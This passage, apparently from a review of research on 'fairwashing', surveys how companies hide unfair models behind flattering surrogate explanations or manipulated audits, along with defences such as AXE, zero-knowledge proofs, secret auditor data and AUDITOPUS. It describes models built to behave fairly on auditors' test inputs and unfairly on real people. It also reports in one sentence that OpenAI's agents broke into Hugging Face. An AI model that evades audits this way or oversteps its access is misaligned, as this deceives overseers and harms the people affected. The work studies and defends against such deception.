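A better defence of the method is that people who complain are not a random sample. Suppose half of the people rejected by the invented model join the suing group, but only a tenth of those it accepted. The acceptance rates among complainants are then about 23% and 12%, so the measured gap is 0.11 instead of 0.20. $T$ and $F$ are less sensitive to this, since each describes only people who received the same decision from the model. They stay the same on average if, among those people, joining the group is unrelated to the surrogate's decision. But the estimate of $T$ is unreliable when few complainants were accepted.

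Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, object that the company knows which decisions the auditor will compare the surrogate with, because its own model produces them. They equate this weakness with what the 2022 paper calls "irreducibility", which is a different problem. Irreducibility is the understatement that remains when error rates are equal, and it would exist even if the company knew nothing about the audit.

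Their point about the company's knowledge still holds. In the test with the informed adversary, the company could use what it knew to hide the whole gap at a threshold of 0.2, but not at 0.1. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a platform which knows the auditor's yardstick can always appear fair and honest, but their theorem assumes that some model meets both demands. At the stricter threshold, the adversary found no such surrogate.

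### Testing explanations of single decisions

FRAUD-Detect applies to surrogates that explain a whole model. Tools such as LIME and SHAP instead list the features that mattered most in one decision. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) tested a method called AXE on fairwashed explanations from such tools. They recreated the attack by Slack and colleagues, which alters models so that they discriminate against real people but behave differently on the invented people that LIME and SHAP use as test cases.

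AXE tests an explanation using only real people's data. For each person, it finds the people most similar on the features that the explanation ranks highest, ignoring all other features, and uses the model's decisions about them to predict its decision about that person. The score is the share of correct predictions over the dataset. If a lender's model bases its decisions on gender but the explanation attributes them to the length of the loan, applicants with similar loan lengths will have received mixed decisions, and the predictions will often be wrong.

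The researchers compared explanations that named the protected feature with explanations that named a decoy, using ten altered models trained on German credit records, COMPAS and a dataset on crime in US communities. AXE scored the correct explanations higher in all ten cases, giving them at least 0.955 and the decoys 0.68 to 0.77. Two rival metrics, which alter a person's features and measure how the model's output changes, failed in half of their tests. They also query the model about invented people, which makes them vulnerable to the same manipulation.

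The perfect result comes from a favourable test, in which each model relied on a single protected feature and the researchers knew which explanation was correct because they wrote the competing explanations by hand. An auditor with only the company's explanation would have to judge whether 0.75 is a bad score, although the auditor could also score every other feature to see whether one does better. AXE is better at exposing an irrelevant decoy than a plausible stand-in, because if a model decides by race, an explanation that cites a postcode closely tied to race will also score well.

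### Proofs that keep the model secret

Companies can justify offering a surrogate by saying that the model is a trade secret. Zero-knowledge proofs weaken this excuse because they let a company convince others that a statement about its model is true without revealing the model. The company first publishes a commitment, which reveals nothing about the model, but the company cannot later change which model it committed to. With each decision, the company can then prove that the decision came from the committed model. If customers receive and check these proofs, the company can no longer have one model certified and use another on them.

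Confidential-PROFITT, a system for decision trees from another team led by Shamsabadi, combines a training method that favours fairness with a proof that a company's finished tree meets set limits on demographic parity or equalized odds. According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026), the proof concerns the training data the company has committed to. It does not establish that these data are genuine or representative of the company's customers, so the system depends on the company being honest about them.

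*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) needs no reference dataset because it certifies individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment. Each customer of a neural network gets a proof of the model's output and of a minimum level of fairness around their own case. This suits a rejected applicant who wants to know whether a different gender would have changed the decision. It gives a regulator no assurance before the model is in use, and it does not certify the gap between groups, which can be large even when each person is treated like the people most similar to them.

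*OATH* (2024), by Franzese and colleagues, returns to group fairness and involves customers in the audit. The auditor first checks the model on a calibration dataset. Once the model is in use, the auditor receives commitments to customers' queries and the model's answers, and can later verify that the answers were fair and came from the certified model. The number of answers to verify stays roughly constant as the service grows, and the system can handle networks with tens of millions of parameters. If the company chooses the calibration data, the first check proves little, but the later one still covers real queries. The later check depends on the company, customers and auditor not colluding. A company that could pass off its own staff as customers might fill the record with favourable cases.

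*FairZK* (2025) describes a way to measure fairness from the model's parameters and some aggregate information about the inputs, without a specific dataset. The system produced a proof for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds, so computing time is no longer an obvious reason to refuse to provide a proof. The guarantee still depends on whether the aggregate information describes the people the model will be used on.

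The choice of data was a widespread weakness. Luck and colleagues reviewed nine certification schemes and found six, including Confidential-PROFITT, at least partly vulnerable to companies that know or control the data behind the proof. The proofs were cryptographically valid, but they established too little about how the model would behave on new people.

Their remedy is for the company to commit to its model before the auditor draws fresh cases from the relevant population. In an accuracy audit with 10,000 such cases, a model whose true error rate exceeds the limit by more than four percentage points has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing. The researchers showed that the same approach works for demographic parity. The auditor needs to be able to keep obtaining new, representative data, because the company learns the cases used in each audit.

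*ExpProof* (2025) applies the same tools to explanations. The company commits to its model's weights and to the random numbers that LIME will use, and the settings for LIME are public. For each decision, the customer receives the output, the explanation, and a proof that both came from the committed model under those settings. This enforces much of what Hinns and colleagues recommended against cherry-picking, since the company can't rerun LIME until it gets an explanation it likes. But the proof only shows that the company ran LIME correctly, so a model built to fool LIME, like those of Slack and colleagues, would produce a misleading explanation with a valid proof.

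## From misleading explanations to misleading audits, 2022 to 2026

An auditor who distrusts a company's explanations can ignore them, send test cases to the model and work out the demographic parity gap from its answers. To hide the gap, the company must then distort the measurement. It can give the auditor different answers from the ones customers get, supply flattering data, or change the model once the audit is over. Since about 2023, many researchers have called these deceptions fairwashing too.

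### How the word changed its meaning

The ideas of misleading explanations and misleading audits both date from 2019, and Satoshi Hara worked on both. He was one of the six researchers who defined fairwashing that year, and he co-wrote *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019). That paper describes a company that picks records so that an auditing tool gives a good result, then publishes them as a benchmark dataset as evidence of its fairness. Fukuchi and colleagues found this fraud difficult to detect, both in theory and in experiments. They called their subject "fake fairness" rather than fairwashing.

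The two meanings merged in 2023, when Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues published *On the relevance of APIs facing fairwashed audits*. They studied platforms that give regulators false data through an API, an official channel for requesting data by software, to "appear compliant with the law". They called this fairwashing and cited the 2019 and 2021 papers by Aïvodji and colleagues as evidence that platforms can do it, although both papers concerned explanations. In the 2019 scenario, the company falsifies no decisions, and it could show its surrogate to a customer as easily as to an auditor.

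The merger had some justification. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, discussing FRAUD-Detect, compared the black-box model to the service users encounter and the surrogate to the answers a regulator gets. In both cases the company uses an unfair model and shows a fairer one.

Later authors have used the word inconsistently. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) uses "fairwashing" for audit manipulation in general and examines how far a company can alter an audit sample before statistical tests detect it. *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations* (Laurindo Monteiro and Loubes, 2026) uses related mathematics to alter data, but only to test how models react. Sébastien Gambs, another of the six, has stayed closer to the original meaning. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*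 (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, refers to "fairwashed" explanations but treats altered answers as a separate problem.

In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) wrongly credit the 2019 paper with a "theoretical analysis" of which classifiers a company can fairwash. Aïvodji and colleagues offered definitions, a search algorithm and experiments on two datasets, but no such theory.

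This mistake affects one of the survey's main arguments. Popoola and Sheppard claim that no post-hoc explanation method can certify a model's reasoning as fair from the model's inputs and outputs alone. Their proof requires a model that behaves fairly on the auditor's queries and unfairly on real people, and they cite the 2019 and 2022 fairwashing papers for its construction. But those papers describe how to construct misleading surrogates. Slack and colleagues built the kind of model the proof requires, and it worked by detecting the artificial cases that LIME and SHAP generate. The proof therefore doesn't cover an auditor whose queries resemble ordinary customers' data.

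### What the wider meaning gains and blurs

The wider meaning does highlight a mathematical problem that misleading explanations and misleading audits share. In their 2025 paper on auditing with prior knowledge, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues described the best manipulation as the set of answers that passes the fairness test while changing as few of the model's real answers as possible. They pointed out that the 2021 search for fairer surrogates fits this description. Standard methods for repairing unfair models also fit it, and the researchers used four of them as manipulations, so a company could cheat an audit with the same methods it could have used to fix its model.

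But the single word covers deceptions that call for different evidence:

| What the company does | What misleads the auditor | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Shows a fairer-looking surrogate | The explanation | The model's real decisions |
| Picks or alters the audit data | The sample | The full dataset |
| Answers the auditor differently | The decisions | Answers to ordinary users, or independent data |
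| Changes the model after the audit | The certificate | Proof of which model is in use |
| Recruits some of the auditors | Their reports | Inconsistencies between reports |
| Picks a convenient fairness measure | The choice of measure | A measure fixed in advance |

An auditor can check a surrogate against the decisions that complainants received, but if the company's answers are false, the auditor needs another source of truth. A company can also excuse a poor surrogate more easily than lies to a regulator, because a surrogate is openly an approximation and the company can defend its flaws as simplification.

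### Private data as a yardstick

An auditor needs some idea of what an honest answer would look like to recognise a false one. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues call this the auditor prior and define it as the set of models that the auditor could reasonably expect. Because a platform that knows the prior can deceive the auditor, they propose that auditors collect labelled data and keep it secret. For a social media platform, this data could include posts that any sound moderation system should allow.

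The auditor sends these cases to the platform and counts how many answers differ from the labels. Too many differences suggest manipulation, but the auditor can't demand perfect agreement because even an honest platform's model makes mistakes.

Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 cases, 500 from each group, and tolerates 150 errors because the best available models make about that many. If the platform's own model makes 120 errors, the platform can falsify 30 answers without exceeding the limit, even if each one adds an error. Each false answer narrows the gap by 0.002, so the platform can hide a gap of 0.06. It can hide more if some false answers match the labels.

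In experiments with employment records from Minnesota and photographs of celebrities, platforms could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues then based the detection limit on the accuracy of the best model and varied the size of the audit from 100 to 5,000 cases. The amount that a platform could hide fell to zero as the audit grew in only one of four set-ups, predicting whether a celebrity was smiling. Smiles are easy to recognise, so the auditor could set a strict limit. Loan defaults and reoffending are much harder to predict, which suggests that the method would be weaker where unfair decisions do more damage.

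The method also fails if the private labels show no gap. In that case, making the answers fairer tends to bring them closer to the labels, and under the researchers' assumptions the chance of detection is zero.

### Asking as a regulator and as a user

The 2023 paper had proposed a different source of truth, the service that ordinary users see. An auditor can query the official API and also collect data from the public website like a mystery shopper, using accounts or programs. If the two sets of data differ, the platform may be treating the regulator differently from ordinary users.

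Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated a video platform that paid a third of its 1,000 creators ten cents per view and the rest one cent. Their fairness rule required the more popular of two creators to earn more in over 80% of comparisons, but the platform's true figure was 77.6%. The platform could appear to comply by understating the pay of a fifth of the better-paid creators. An auditor who used just over half of about 200 queries for cross-checks had a 96% chance of finding at least one inconsistency. That chance depends on how many answers are false and how closely the two sources being cross-checked correspond.

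The researchers also proved that the method has a built-in limit. An auditor needs the API only when it reveals something necessary for the audit that users can't see, and then the auditor has to take at least some of the API's answers on trust. Checking the answers that overlap with public data can still catch a careless platform, but the check is weakest for the information that regulators most need an API to obtain.

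It also assumes that the platform doesn't recognise the undercover auditor. Automated collection makes this difficult, since platforms try to detect and limit bots. Even when the auditor finds a discrepancy, a court might not accept the collected data as evidence.

### Hiding the questions

Godinot and colleagues showed that a company needs to falsify few answers when it knows the audit cases. With 400 cases split equally between two groups, it can remove an excess gap of 0.01 by falsifying two answers. If the auditor already knows the true answers to 20 of the 400, and the company can't tell which 20, the chance of catching at least one false answer is about 10%.

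Godinot and colleagues propose making the company answer a much larger set of cases than the auditor will check. The auditor then retrieves the answers it needs using private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique for reading database entries without revealing which ones. The company cannot concentrate its lies on the audited cases, so it has to lie more across the whole set. They proved that this makes detection more likely, and an extension of the technique can stop the company from changing its answers later.

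A company can still answer the whole set with a fairer model than the one it uses on customers. The auditor therefore still needs some independently known answers, but no longer has to rely on the company being unable to guess what the auditor knows. The protocol also requires a regulator with the power to impose it.

### Changing the model after the audit

Even a completely honest audit may say little about the model a company uses afterwards. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much worse a certified model could become if the company only had to keep its answers to the audited cases unchanged. They proved that the largest possible increase in the demographic parity gap is at least

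$$\frac{N-B}{s_{\max}}$$

whenever this number is positive. $B$ is the number of audited cases, and $s_{\max}$ is the size of the larger group. $N$ counts the people whose decisions the company could reverse to widen the gap, namely those it rejected in the favoured group and those it accepted in the other one.

Take two groups of 500 people each. The certified model accepts 300 of the first group and 250 of the second, a gap of 0.10. The company could widen it by accepting the 200 people it rejected in the first group and rejecting the 250 it accepted in the second, so $N=450$. If the auditor checks 100 cases, the gap can later rise by

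$$\frac{450-100}{500}=0.70$$

to 0.80. This would happen if the auditor spent all 100 checks on accepted members of the second group. The company could then accept everyone in the first group and only those 100 people in the second.

The auditor in this example chose unusually well, since the company would want to reverse all 100 cases. A random sample of the same size would contain only about 45 such cases, which would allow an increase of about 0.81. To rule out any increase, the auditor would have to check all 450. In a population of millions, an ordinary audit would barely restrict the company.

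The result assumes that a company can use any model that repeats the audited answers, however bizarre its other decisions. When Verma and colleagues limited the company to logistic regressions and neural networks, the increases stayed below the theoretical figure. Larger audits reduced the increases but did not eliminate them. A real company that suddenly accepted everyone in one group would also attract attention. The bound therefore does not predict well what companies will do, but it is a good reason not to treat a certificate as a lasting guarantee. Repeated audits would help, as would the cryptographic commitments that tie a company to one model.

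### When some of the auditors are dishonest

The defences so far assume an honest auditor. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) considers audits of large language models by several organisations, some of which secretly work for the model's provider. Hospitals or employers might audit a model together because each has too few cases to judge it alone. They can't share confidential records, so they share only the number of people in each group who received a favourable decision.

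This makes it easy for auditors to lie. In a simulated audit of a model that flagged comments as toxic, adding two dishonest auditors to 20 honest ones was enough to make a gap of about 0.23 look acceptable. The dishonest auditors' figures were plausible because honest auditors with unusual data also reported unusual results. Discarding outliers would have removed some of the data that made the audit representative.

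Biswas and colleagues' system, AUDITOPUS, collects the counts over several rounds and compares each auditor's reports with their earlier ones. Honest auditors keep drawing cases from the same records, so their reports stay fairly consistent. Dishonest auditors have to keep adjusting their figures to cancel out everyone else's, and AUDITOPUS gives less weight to reports that change like this. It reduced the error in the measured gap by up to 78% on average compared with no defence. Even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest, no moderately or very unfair model passed as fair. Models close to the limit were harder to judge because a small error could reverse the verdict.

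Biswas and colleagues assumed that dishonest auditors do not coordinate and that the provider answers audit queries as it would any others. AUDITOPUS therefore does not protect honest auditors from a provider that lies to them, the problem that private data and undercover queries address.

### Access, regulation and the press

This work bears on a dispute over what auditors should be allowed to see. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Companies resist giving more because they want to protect trade secrets and private data. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested what wider access adds in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* More data and computing power helped more with measuring a fairness gap than seeing the model's internal calculations did, but access to those calculations was decisive for detecting manipulation.

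For their manipulation test, Goyal and colleagues used 1,500 small classifiers and asked the auditor to tell whether the developer had reported the model's real answer to a query or its answer to a different one. They call this substitution "fair-washing", although it need not involve fairness. Their result supports Casper's position, but only if the company can't also falsify the internal data.

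Goyal and colleagues also describe how little authority outside investigators may have in practice. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, the only external investigation consisted of three researchers working at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Investigators working under these conditions would find it hard to rule out deception, although the conditions don't prove that any occurred.

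In debates about regulation, researchers mostly cite fairwashing to warn that legally required checks may be easy to cheat. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues raised it in 2023 because the EU's Digital Services Act envisaged data access through official interfaces, so a platform would know exactly when a regulator was looking. Biswas and colleagues cite the AI Act and New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, as reasons to make audits harder to manipulate. Lafargue and colleagues connect the problem to Article 9 of the AI Act, which obliges providers of high-risk systems to identify and reduce risks. They propose that a supervisory authority with access to the full dataset check whether the company gave its auditor a representative sample.

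Writing in the German trade magazine *IT Finanzmagazin*, Tobias Weitzel (2026) extended "fairwashing" to mean choosing whichever fairness measure, method of summarising results and pass mark make a system look best. Weitzel counted more than 70 fairness measures, some of which a system cannot satisfy together when groups differ in, for example, their loan default rates. A lender with applicants from 50 countries could make 1,225 pairwise comparisons and would then have to decide how to combine them. Every published figure might be correct, so neither undercover queries nor cryptographic proofs would reveal the selective reporting. Weitzel has a commercial interest in the problem as a developer of AI compliance tools for a Frankfurt company, although this does not affect the arithmetic.

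### Documented cases

Most of the real cases that researchers cite are weaker evidence of manipulation than their use in these papers suggests. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues mention inconsistencies in data that Meta gave to scientists through Social Science One, a data-sharing programme. The errors undermined published research, but neither Garcia Bourrée's team nor Godinot's cites evidence that Meta introduced them on purpose.

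Both groups also mention a study of political polarisation on Facebook in 2020, during which Meta changed the algorithm under investigation without notice. The change could have distorted the results, but it would count as audit manipulation only if Meta had made it to influence the study, and the lack of notice does not establish that.

TikTok's case is similar. Godinot and colleagues cite work by Entrena-Serrano and others (2025) on data from research interfaces that did not match what users experienced. They list this mismatch among the practical difficulties of auditing, separately from deliberate manipulation. Missing or wrong data can mislead an auditor as badly as a lie, but they do not prove that a platform intended to deceive.

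A 2025 Reuters investigation of Meta's Ad Library, a public database of advertisements, provides stronger evidence of intent. As Godinot and colleagues summarise it, Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for fraudulent advertisements. It then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted what they found, which made the problem look smaller and helped it avoid stricter rules. If the report is accurate, Meta deliberately shaped what the regulators saw. But it did this by removing real advertisements, and the case concerned fraud, not discrimination by a model.

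Volkswagen's emissions scandal, which Lafargue and colleagues use as a comparison, is a clearer example of cheating. The company's cars recognised test conditions and temporarily reduced their emissions, much like a model that behaves fairly only during an audit. However, the scandal involved neither machine learning nor fairness.

None of these cases involves a misleading surrogate, so none matches the 2019 scenario. This is only weak evidence that the scenario has never happened, because customers and auditors would have no obvious reason to question the explanation if the deception succeeded. Proving it would require both the real model and evidence of why the company chose the surrogate.
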